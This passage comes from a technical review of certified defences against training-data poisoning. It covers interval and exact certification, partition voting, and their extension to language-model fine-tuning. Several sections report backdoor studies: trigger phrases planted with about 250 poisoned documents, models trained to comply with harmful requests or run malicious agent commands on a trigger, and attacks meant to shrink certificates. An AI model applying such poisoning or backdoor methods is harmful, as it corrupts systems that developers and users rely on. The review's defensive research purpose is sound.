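| Household power use, 2.05 million records | A network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Up to 10,000 | Useful limits on error even when the attacker may slightly alter every record |
| MNIST | A linear classifier on 32 numbers per image | 60,000 | Better than randomised smoothing for a few label flips, always worse than voting |
| Retinal scans, normal or abnormal | The final dense layer of a small image network | 6,000 | About 600 flipped labels per batch bring guaranteed accuracy down to its level before fine-tuning |
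| Steering angles from road images | The dense layers of PilotNet, a driving network | 10,000 | Limits on error when 300 labels per batch may shift by up to 0.01 |

In the third row, 600 labels are 20% of the newly added scans in each batch. Beyond that point, the certificate no longer shows that fine-tuning on the new scans is better than leaving the model alone. The same model had little protection against backdoors. Even with no poisoned training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when each pixel of a test image could change by up to 0.009.

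Sosnin and colleagues report that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. However, each run covers only the budget chosen in advance, so plotting certified accuracy against r takes several runs. A voting ensemble gives a radius for every input without further training.

### Tighter bounds on each step

Lorenz and colleagues tighten the bounds by solving each training step as an optimisation problem. They write the whole step as a set of equations and inequalities, then use a solver to find the lowest and highest value each weight can take. In the example with one weight, this recovers the true range.

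The method also tracks connections inside a network. In their example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ can each lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and the network's output is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Interval arithmetic treats the two parts as independent. The first can be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so it gives an upper limit of 2 for the first minus the second. But the first part can never exceed the second, because both depend on the same inputs. The solver takes this into account and finds the correct limit of 0.

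This formulation also allows threat models that intervals cannot represent, such as an attacker who can only increase a value or can alter only one class. It requires solving two optimisation problems per weight at every step, so a network with 10,000 weights would need 20,000 per step. Between steps, the method still reduces the result to a separate interval for each weight, which discards information about how the weights vary together.

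That last loss is large. Sosnin and colleagues compared several methods on a classifier with ten weights, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, with an attacker who could flip one label. The total width is the sum of the widths of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact solver | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
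| Exact solver | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact solver | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 3 minutes |

Solving each step exactly removed less than half the width. Solving five steps at a time removed most of the rest. Solving all 14 together left less than a twentieth of the original width and was also faster than solving five at a time, partly because the solver needed limits only for the final weights. The researchers then retrained the model with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn and confirmed that the attacker could reach both ends of every interval.

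### Exact certification

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, removes the intervals. Its method is sound, as AGT is, meaning that every guarantee it certifies holds. It is also complete, which AGT is not, so it can certify any guarantee that holds, provided that the solver finishes.

A mixed-integer programme is an integer programme in which some variables, such as the weights here, need not be whole numbers. This one covers the attack, the training and the test together. As in the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues, each training example has a variable s that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, with a total of at most r. If the original label is y (0 or 1), the poisoned label ỹ, also 0 or 1, has to satisfy

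y(1 − s) ≤ ỹ ≤ y(1 − s) + s.

With s = 0 this forces ỹ to equal y, and with s = 1 it allows either label.

The training steps become further constraints. Most are ordinary equations, such as "new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient". Others multiply two unknowns, because both the weights and the poisoned inputs can vary. Functions with a kink, such as z = max(0, u) in the hinge loss, need an extra variable h that is 0 or 1 and a constant K larger than u can ever be in size:

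u ≤ z ≤ u + K(1 − h) and 0 ≤ z ≤ Kh.

If h is 1, z equals u, and if h is 0, z equals 0. One more variable for each test input records whether the trained model gets it wrong, and the solver maximises the number of errors.

As the solver runs, it keeps track of the best attack it has found and a limit that no attack can exceed, much like the 2017 algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues. When the best attack matches the limit, the defender knows the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

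The constraints can describe a neural network, but the experiments used only linear models with at most ten inputs. The training sets were also tiny, and each problem had a time limit of one hour:

- On Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, the attacker could replace eight of 80 training examples with anything in the permitted range.
- On a diabetes dataset, the attacker could shift 50 of 320 labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.
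- On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the attacker could flip some of 100 labels. The solver proved the exact worst case only for budgets of up to five flips.

The number of possible attacks helps explain that last limit. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For budgets of around four flips, the researchers could get an exact answer by retraining the model on every possible combination. Earlier interval and optimisation methods certified none of the test predictions in any of these experiments, because a few poisoned examples have a large effect on such a small training set.

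### Why exact answers are hard

Faster solvers would raise these limits, but *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the difficulty to remain. It considers an attacker who flips training labels to get one test input classified with a chosen label. The input's robustness is defined as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the test input the attacker's label. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

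The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. It turns the network into training data:

- Each point becomes an example labelled −1, with a 1 in that point's own position and 0 elsewhere.
- Each link becomes an example labelled +1, with a 1 in the positions of its two points and in one extra position.
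- The test input has a 1 only in the extra position, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

Suppose the classifier adds up the weights of the positions that contain a 1. To label the test input −1, it needs a negative weight in the extra position. A link can then keep its label of +1 only if at least one of its two points has a positive weight, so the attacker has to flip that point's label. Flipping the link's own label instead doesn't reduce the number of flips. The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the labels of the smallest set of points that touches every link, which is two points for a triangle.

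The published argument fails for classifiers that add a constant to the score, which the theorem also covers. For the triangle, a classifier with every weight equal to 1 and a constant of −2 fits all six examples and labels the test input −1 without any flips. The theorem still holds, because the argument is easily repaired by adding copies of an all-zero example labelled +1, one more copy than there are points. The constant must then be zero or positive unless the attacker flips all the copies, which takes more flips than flipping every point.

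Exact robustness is too hard to compute for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they divide the training set into parts, find the exact robustness of each part with an integer programme and add up the results. The sum is valid because any classifier that gives the test input the attacker's label must contradict at least as many labels in each part as that part's robustness. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label to the training set, train a classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong. This count is an upper limit because flipping those labels produces a training set that the classifier fits perfectly.

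They tested 15 datasets. On an eight-core computer, the lower limit took less than four minutes per test input on average, and the upper limit less than two. Four of the datasets show how far apart the limits can be:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 784 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
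| Loan applications | 11,200 | 18 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 |

The average lower limit was below 1 on 11 of the 15 datasets. One reason is that a linear classifier with many features can fit almost any labels on a small number of examples, so a small part of the data may need no flips. The limit also varied widely between inputs. On the census data, it was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them.

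Neither limit certifies a particular trained model. Suppose the clean data can be separated perfectly and an input has a robustness of ten. After five well-chosen flips, the original classifier and the attacker's classifier each get five labels wrong. A learner that minimises errors might choose either, so five flips may be enough to change the prediction. Making as many flips as the upper limit may not change it, because the learner may find a different classifier that fits the poisoned labels. When the researchers made the flips and retrained, the model predicted the attacker's label for only 17% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the census inputs, but for nearly all the inputs in a dataset of tweets.

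The theorem is about worst cases, so a solver may still handle many real datasets quickly. It also does not rule out useful certificates, because a defender who wants protection against ten flips only has to prove that ten are too few, not find the exact number that would succeed. But unless P = NP, no method can be fast, sound and complete on every dataset. For neural networks, Lorenz and colleagues cite a proof that computing exact bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which researchers believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

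### Comparison with voting

The clearest advantage of these methods is that they need only one model. In the MNIST comparison, the voting ensemble's 3,000 models took about 20 hours to train and used 3,000 times the memory of one model, while AGT finished in a few seconds. This is partly because AGT certified a linear classifier, which is much simpler than each model in the ensemble.

Voting can certify far larger models. Its proof uses vote counts rather than the internals of the networks, so the base models can be any size. Wang and Feizi used it with 16 networks on 1.28 million images. AGT has been applied to PilotNet, but only to the training of its last few layers, and exact certification has so far handled only models with about ten weights.

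Exact certification gives the tightest possible answer on problems small enough to solve. On larger ones, AGT's bounds are so loose that voting gave stronger guarantees at every budget in the MNIST test, even though the proof for voting assumes that a single poison can control an entire base model. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. AGT could then provide a lower bound on the number of poisons needed to change each base model's vote, similar to the bounds Mohgaonkar and colleagues have already computed for label flips.

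## Can the certificates cover language models?

Researchers have extended voting certificates to generated text, but so far only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing language model to a task. The results below do not cover pretraining, in which a model learns from billions of web documents and outsiders can most easily access the data.

### Why the number of poisons matters

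A certificate holds for up to a fixed number of poisoned examples, r, whereas research on attacking language models has usually stated the poisoned share of the training data. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that attackers need a fixed share.

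They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 documents from this result.

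The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

However, 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether that backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a malicious command after clean post-training. With 2,500 poisoned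 documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, even counting every prompt where at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. *SilentCall* (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of a tool-using agent and found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

Extra clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean lists, which lets the model link the German habit to the name. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of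 data on its own could therefore miss the backdoor.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data does help against attacks on overall quality. In the pretraining experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the damage to a model's general performance grew roughly as a power law in the poisoned share of the data.

If backdoors need a fixed number of poisoned examples, the number of partitions needed to certify against them is also fixed. Certifying against 250 insertions requires at least 500 partitions, because the certified radius cannot exceed half the number of partitions. Splitting 260 billion tokens 500 ways leaves 520 million for each base model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original. A larger corpus would allow larger base models without requiring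 more partitions, but the ensemble would always consist of models much weaker than the one it replaces.

### Why a certificate for labels fails for text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A voting certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged. If poisoning changes the third token, the base models continue a different text, and the certificate for the tenth token no longer applies.

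Voting on whole answers would avoid this problem, but no answer would get a large lead, because base models that agree on the content will rarely choose exactly the same words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

A guarantee that poisoning cannot change a model's answer at all may be stricter than a developer needs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability from validity. An answer is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens, and valid if no such attack can produce a particular harmful output.

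Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers "Take two tablets". An attack that changes this to "Please take two tablets" violates stability but does no harm. Validity concerns a dangerous answer that the developer has named in advance, such as "Take ten tablets". A validity certificate covers only that wording, so "Swallow ten tablets" needs a separate certificate.

To certify stability, the base models vote on the first token, the ensemble adds the winner to the text, and all the models continue from there. If the attacker cannot change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would without the attack, so its certificate also holds. The same is true of each later token. The radius for the whole answer is the smallest radius of any token in it.

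For validity, the defender gives the models the prompt plus the beginning of the harmful answer, and calculates how many poisons would make the next harmful token win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over the tokens. This is safe but pessimistic. An attacker who starts from the prompt has to win the vote on every token of the harmful answer, so the largest radius would also be a valid limit for that attacker.

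### How many votes a harmful token needs

The calculation assumes, as the partition proof does, that one poisoned example can completely control one base model. The attacker takes votes from whichever token leads and gives them to the harmful one. Once two tokens are tied for the lead, the attacker has to take votes from both.

Suppose 20 models vote on the word after "Take", and the attacker wants "ten":

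| Models changed | two | one | half | ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

It takes at least six changes, so the certified radius for validity is 5. The prediction is much less stable because a single poison can move one vote from "two" to "one" and tie the score at 8 to 8. The stability radius is therefore 0 if "one" wins ties and 1 if it does not.

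Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this calculation gives the harmful token's final number of votes, which equals the number of changes only if the token starts with no votes. If "ten" and "half" each started with two votes, the formula would give six, although four changes would bring "ten" level with the leaders, because it doesn't subtract the two votes "ten" already had. Their formula for several prompts does subtract the original votes, so this may be only a printing error, but if the experiments used the printed version, some of the reported validity radii are too high.

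### Phrases and conversations

Voting after every token is slow because all the models must wait for each result. In a phrase-level certificate, each model generates several tokens on its own, and the ensemble then votes on the phrase. The proof is the same, with phrases in place of labels. For validity, five-token phrases cut the number of votes, and most of the computation, by a factor of five.

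The drawback is that differently worded phrases split the vote. In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees for the start of an answer were still similar to those for single tokens. Later phrases were more robust, partly because the models tended to produce standard refusals such as "I can't help you with that". A high radius for later phrases therefore reflects a lack of variety in the answers as well as resistance to poisoning.

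The defender has another advantage in a conversation. If the assistant gives a harmful answer and the user asks "Are you sure?", the attacker may need the next answer to be harmful too, in which case the same poisoned data must change the result of several votes. Ghitu and Wicker calculate the worst case with an integer programme based on the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues, which count how many predictions one attack can change.

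The printed programme appears to contain two mistakes. It calculates the share of prompts that the attacker can change, but the theorem uses the result as the share that stays safe. In the programme, the attacker can also gain votes only from models that already choose the harmful token, although the accompanying explanation correctly excludes those models. The collective results therefore need to be checked against the code or an independent implementation.

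### A test on tool calls

The largest test involved an agent that chooses between 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on each partition. They treated every tool other than the ensemble's choice as a harmful output.

| Method | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
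|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | none | 0.3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning in all 16 layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| Fine-tuning in the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the training data and almost the maximum for 500 partitions. It covers 249 insertions or deletions, or 124 replacements. For this median to be correct, at least 499 of the 500 models must have chosen the same tool on half the test prompts. Each model trained on only 100 examples, too few to include every tool. Much of the agreement therefore probably came from the pretrained model they all shared, which the certificate assumes nobody poisoned.

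The ensemble still chose the wrong tool a third of the time. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. They also scored only the choice of tool, not details such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

The ensemble is slow because a single graphics processor runs 500 models in turn. With enough processors in parallel, the time falls back to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation stays the same. Fine-tuning only the last three layers makes the ensemble about six times faster, because its members share the first 13 layers, but it reduces both accuracy and the radius.

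### A test on preference training

Developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Ghitu and Wicker took a public set of such pairs, which Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless, and divided it into 20 partitions. They certified only this fine-tuning stage, for three small models. The table shows the share of prompts whose first token the method could certify against nine poisons, which is close to the limit because the radius cannot exceed ten with 20 partitions.

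| Model | Stability, plain vote | Stability, run-off | Validity, each prompt separately | Validity, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The first token matters because many attacks work by getting a model to begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". For validity, the less safe answer in each pair counted as the harmful output.

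The run-off between the two leading tokens added 16 to 33 percentage points, but it usually added fewer than five on images. Ghitu and Wicker do not explain the difference.

Collective validity stayed above 90%, but these figures are for groups of 100 prompts, not conversations. They guarantee only that a single set of nine poisons leaves most of the group safe. For any particular prompt, the developer has to rely on the much lower figures in the adjacent column.

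Stability also disappeared quickly over longer answers. The plain vote guaranteed about the first six tokens on average against one poison, and less than one token against nine. Validity lasted longer. When the researchers certified each prompt separately, an attacker with one poison could not induce the first 20 to 25 tokens of the harmful answer, and an attacker with nine poisons could not induce the first eight or nine tokens.

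The researchers also ran a backdoor attack that made the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger question. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far beyond the certified budget. They measured the success rate as the increase in how often a model mentioned the subject compared with a clean model. In the most successful case, with OLMo-1B, the rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the ensemble. The rate was lower for the ensemble with all three models and all four subjects.

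The main reason may be that the base models learned the backdoor less well, rather than that voting removed it. Each base model saw only a twentieth of the poisons and trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and there is evidence that backdoors depend on the number of poisons a model sees. If the poisons were spread evenly, about 10% of every partition was poisoned, so no base models trained on clean data could outvote the rest.

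### Splitting words instead of examples

A defender who only needs to classify text can protect against many more poisoned examples. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of every text among several groups and trains one classifier on each group. A hash function assigns each word to a group, so the same word always goes to the same group. If the trigger is the word "actually", it reaches only one classifier, even if the attacker has put it into thousands of training texts.

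The method divides test texts in the same way, and the classifiers vote. A trigger of three words can affect at most three votes, so the proof for partitions applies, with trigger words in place of poisoned examples. Some triggers use sentence structure, such as a subordinate clause at the start of every poisoned text. To remove such patterns, the method sorts the words in each group into a fixed order.

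Pei and colleagues tested three, five and seven groups. With seven, even a unanimous vote tolerates only three trigger words. The film reviews in one dataset average 19 words, so each of seven classifiers must judge a review from fewer than three words on average. Sorting the words into groups also makes the method unsuitable for generating text.

The guarantee doesn't limit the harm from false labels. If the attacker also relabels the poisoned texts, the certificate compares the result with a model trained on texts with false labels but no trigger words. To estimate accuracy in that case, the researchers changed the labels of randomly chosen texts, whereas a real attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

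### Attackers who adapt during training

When a company keeps updating a model with users' feedback, an attacker can see how the model responds and adjust the next poison. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) certify the long-run average loss against such an attacker. At each step, the learner receives one example, which is poisoned with probability α. The attacker knows everything about the learner and may choose any poison from a permitted set.

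The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible model θ. Write θ′ for the model after the next update, ℓ for the attacker's chosen loss and E for the average over the random next example. For any bounded λ, the long-run average loss cannot exceed

C = max over θ and poisons of [ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)].

By this definition, the loss at each step is at most C plus the expected fall in λ. Each fall starts where the previous one ended, so their total depends only on the first and last values of λ. Divided by the number of steps, that total shrinks to zero, so the long-run average loss is at most C. The defender can try different functions λ and keep the lowest bound.

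Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving halfway towards each new number. Nine tenths of the numbers are clean and equal 0, and the rest come from an attacker who may submit anything between −1 and 1. With squared error as the loss and λ(θ) = 1.6θ², the bound is 0.048. An attacker who always submits 1 causes an average loss of 0.04, so the bound is fairly tight.

Bose and colleagues derived the bound for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, and used it to choose training settings that balance accuracy on clean data against the certified worst case. In one experiment they applied the bound to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that developers can fine-tune the language model to give better ones. A pretrained language model, BERT, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learned to predict people's ratings of helpfulness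 or correctness from those numbers. The attacks they tried caused less loss than the certified bound.

The certificate covers that linear model, on the assumption that BERT is sound. It does not cover a language model that developers later fine-tune with the scores.

### Agreement between data sources

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) address both the computation needed to run many models and an attacker who controls an entire data source. They fine-tune a separate "teacher" model on each source and combine the teachers' predictions to write new training answers. They then fine-tune a single "student" model on those answers, and only the student has to run afterwards.

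One version gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one teacher begins an answer with an advertisement 60% of the time and another does so 1% of the time, the advertisement gets 1% before rescaling. The method depends on more sources teaching the desired behaviour than teaching any single unwanted behaviour.

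The evidence for this defence is experimental. The students kept behaviour that the sources shared, such as ending every answer with a joke, and largely dropped habits that came from only one source. The supporting lemma explains why a common alternative, penalising the student for straying from the teachers' predictions, passes on part of one teacher's bad habit, but it does not prove any limit on what an attacker can do to the student.

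Partition voting could provide such a limit if the defender gave each source its own partition and defined r as the number of corrupted sources. That would require many independent sources, because with only two, as in the joke experiment, one corrupted source would control half the votes.

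## Do the later certificates still depend on clean data?

The 2017 bound on loss could only be calculated from clean data. Most later certificates work on whatever data the defender has, as long as the number of poisons is within the budget. But poisons already in the data can weaken these certificates, and other inputs, such as pretrained models, usually still have to be clean.

### Reversing the attack

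Suppose a company has 10,000 emails and believes that attackers inserted at most eight of them. The company doesn't know which ones, so it cannot recover the clean set. It can still prove that its filter would mark a certain message as legitimate after training on any set that differs from its own by at most eight insertions or deletions. The clean set is one of those sets, because deleting the attackers' emails would produce it, so a filter trained on the clean set would also mark the message as legitimate.

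This argument works whenever the measure of distance is symmetric, meaning that the distance between the clean and poisoned sets is the same in either direction. The symmetric difference, the number of replaced examples and the number of flipped labels all have this property.

Levine and Feizi's theorem on partition voting measures how far apart two training sets are by their symmetric difference, and it holds whether the set it starts from is clean or poisoned. So, as Ghitu and Wicker point out, the method does not assume clean training data.

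Differential privacy is symmetric too, because its definition covers every pair of training sets that differ by one example, in either order. The defender can estimate the label probabilities p₁ and p₂ by training on the data in hand, then use the usual formula to check whether clean data would have given the same most likely label. The bound on average loss also works in both directions. Suppose δ is 0, rε is 0.5, and models trained on the data in hand have an expected loss of 0.2 on trustworthy test data. Clean training data would have given an expected loss between 0.12 and 0.33.

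If the attacker can make only one kind of change, such as inserting examples, the defender has to check the reverse change. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) does this for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. Its attacker only inserts examples, so it considers every training set that can be made by deleting up to r examples. With 13 examples and r = 2 there are 92 such sets, few enough to train a tree on each. For larger datasets, the paper's tool calculates ranges that cover all the possible trees at once, much as AGT does for weights. In 90 seconds, the tool proved that one handwritten seven from MNIST-1-7 would keep its label even if attackers had inserted up to 192 of the 13,007 training images.

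The radius can differ greatly between insertions and deletions. In the earlier bagging example with 60,000 images, the certificate covered 395 insertions but 1,574 deletions. A defender who suspects past insertions can use the larger figure, because getting back to the clean set takes only deletions. However, the insertions may already have reduced the lead.

The certificate must also be valid on the poisoned set. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes certificates that hold for every training set from those that hold only for most sets drawn from the clean distribution. Partition voting certificates hold for every set. A certificate that holds only for most sets is of little use here, because the attacker may have produced one of the exceptions. Bagging's small chance of error is less of a problem, because it comes from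 the defender's own random draws and stays small as long as the attacker could not predict them.

### How poisons weaken the certificate

Poisons within the certified radius cannot change a prediction, but they can reduce the radius that the defender sees. The size of this reduction follows from Levine and Feizi's theorem, though the derivation below is new and not taken from their paper.

Suppose five base models vote on an email. Under any tie-breaking rule, a lead of at least 2r + 1 votes certifies the result against r poisons. The table shows the worst effect one poison can have.

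| Votes on clean data | Clean radius | Votes after one poison | Radius the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 3 to 2 | 0 |
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the poison doesn't change the result, as the theorem guarantees. But the defender sees only the vote of 3 to 2, which could also have come from a clean vote of 2 to 3, so this prediction can't be certified against one poison, while the prediction in the second row can.

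Each poison can cut the lead by two votes, so r poisons can cut the radius by r. To be sure of a radius of at least r when training on the poisoned data, the defender needs a radius of at least 2r on the clean data. Since the radius cannot exceed half the number of partitions, this takes about 4r partitions. Against 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, the defender would need about 1,000 partitions instead of 500. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's median radius was nine, so the defender could be sure of certifying half the test images against only four poisons already in the data.

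The same rule applies to any method that calculates the exact radius, because that radius depends on the distance to the nearest training set that gives a different result, and r changes can shorten this distance by at most r. The rule also holds for the privacy formula, because r poisons can reduce ln(p₁/p₂) by at most 2rε. In the earlier example with a radius of 14, the defender could be sure of certifying against seven poisons already present.

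Bagging can lose more of its radius. In the example with 60,000 images, the clean radius was 374 replacements, but the defender could be sure of a certificate only against at most 158 replacements already in the data, even with exact vote shares. AGT has no comparable limit, because poisons might also widen the intervals it calculates.

An attacker might poison data just to weaken a certificate. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes such an attack on a related certificate, which protects a trained classifier against altered test images. The attack slightly alters training images but keeps their original labels, and is designed to shrink the certified radius for a chosen class.

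A defender who knows that some of the data are clean can recover part of the loss. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) separates examples known to be clean from those an attacker may have reached, and argues against treating the two groups the same way. In partition voting, for instance, the defender could give the trusted examples to every base model. Each poisoned example would still affect only one vote, and the base models would have more training data.

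### What the defender still has to trust

Label smoothing and partition voting for label flips both rely on genuine inputs, and preparing the data can create the same dependence. When Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT against label flips on MNIST, they first reduced each image to 32 numbers with a method fitted to the images. This step is safe only if the images are clean, which they assumed. The symmetry argument doesn't help here because it covers only training sets with the same inputs and different labels.

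Pretrained models are a bigger problem, because developers often train them on web data that many outsiders can influence. Voting, privacy-based and AGT certificates have all relied on such models in experiments. A poisoned example in the pretraining data does not count towards r, but it could affect every prediction.

Developers often try several training settings and keep the ones that work best on validation data, which are examples held back for this purpose. If the validation data contain poisons, the attacker can also affect which settings are chosen. The certificate remains true for the chosen settings, but it compares the model with one trained on clean data using those same settings, even though the developer might have chosen others with clean validation data.

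The number of partitions raises the same issue. A defender can avoid it by fixing the settings in advance. In partition voting, the defender can also choose each base model's learning rate using only the data in that model's partition, so each poisoned example still affects at most one vote.

AGT and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* calculate their guarantees around one training set. The guarantees still apply if that set is already poisoned, provided the threat model is symmetric, as it is for small changes and for replacements. If an attacker changed a pixel by at most 0.01, restoring it is also a change of at most 0.01, and undoing a replacement is another replacement. For replacements, exact certification also requires a permitted range of inputs that includes the clean examples the attacker removed.

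Some threat models are not symmetric, so a defender whose data may already be poisoned has to certify against the reverse of the attacker's change. AGT's certificate for deletions covers past insertions, because deleting the inserted examples restores the clean set. It does not cover past deletions, since the defender would have to consider every example that might be missing. Similarly, if an attacker can only increase a value, as in one of Lorenz and colleagues' threat models, the defender has to certify against decreases.

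Finally, every certificate depends on an upper limit on r that nobody can observe. A large radius does not show that there are few poisons. With 250 partitions, an attacker who places one poison in each could, in the worst case, produce a unanimous vote for the wrong label. The defender would see a radius of about 125, the highest possible. The certificate would still be valid, because it does not cover 250 poisons. A defender therefore has to estimate r from other information, such as how many examples came from sources that strangers can edit.

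### Why benchmark results do not carry over

Researchers usually measure certified accuracy after training on a public dataset they presume to be clean. The resulting guarantee covers a future attack on that dataset.

A company whose data already contain ten poisons may calculate a much lower certified accuracy, even if its model is equally accurate. With partition voting, its certified accuracy at ten poisons could be as low as the figure for 20 poisons calculated from clean data. In the invented example with 1,000 test images, that would be 28% instead of 64%.

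The company also needs test data with correct labels. If it sets aside part of the poisoned data for testing, the attacker may have chosen some of the labels, and a model that has learned those labels will appear more accurate than it is. Results vary between datasets, so the company can't assume that a published figure applies to its own data.

### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A prediction that matches the clean model's prediction can still be wrong, and Gao and colleagues note that a learner usually cannot be certain which of its predictions are right.

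*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) shows how to certify correctness from poisoned data, but under a much stronger assumption. The defender must know a class of rules, such as all linear classifiers, in which at least one rule labels every clean example and every test input correctly.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 training emails and wants to classify a new message. The best linear classifier that marks the message as spam gets 10 training labels wrong, and the best one that marks it as legitimate gets 60 wrong. Assume the true rule is linear and fits every clean email, so it can be wrong only on poisoned ones. If the attacker replaced at most 59 emails, the true rule must mark the message as spam. The assumption also implies that at least 10 emails are poisoned, since every linear classifier gets at least 10 labels wrong.

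This method also loses a factor of two when the data contain poisons, and Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss. Suppose two rules give different labels to the new message and to ten training examples. If the first rule is true, the attacker can change five of those ten labels to match the second. If the second is true, the attacker can produce the same dataset by changing the other five. No learner can distinguish the two cases, so none can guarantee a correct answer against five poisons, even though the two clean datasets differ in ten labels.

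The guarantee can still cover many inputs. Balcan and colleagues calculate that a learner of linear classifiers with enough data can certify over 80% of inputs against 1% poison, when the inputs are nine-dimensional and spread evenly through a ball. But few real datasets fit a simple rule perfectly, and the guarantee is weaker when no rule in the class does. An attacker can then cause certified mistakes, though only on inputs that every low-error rule in the class also gets wrong. Finding the best rule for each label can also take a very long time.

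### Comparison of the methods

The table lists what must be clean for each method. All the methods also assume that the attacker's budget is limited and that the attacker did not influence the training settings.

| Method | Kind of guarantee | What must be clean | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
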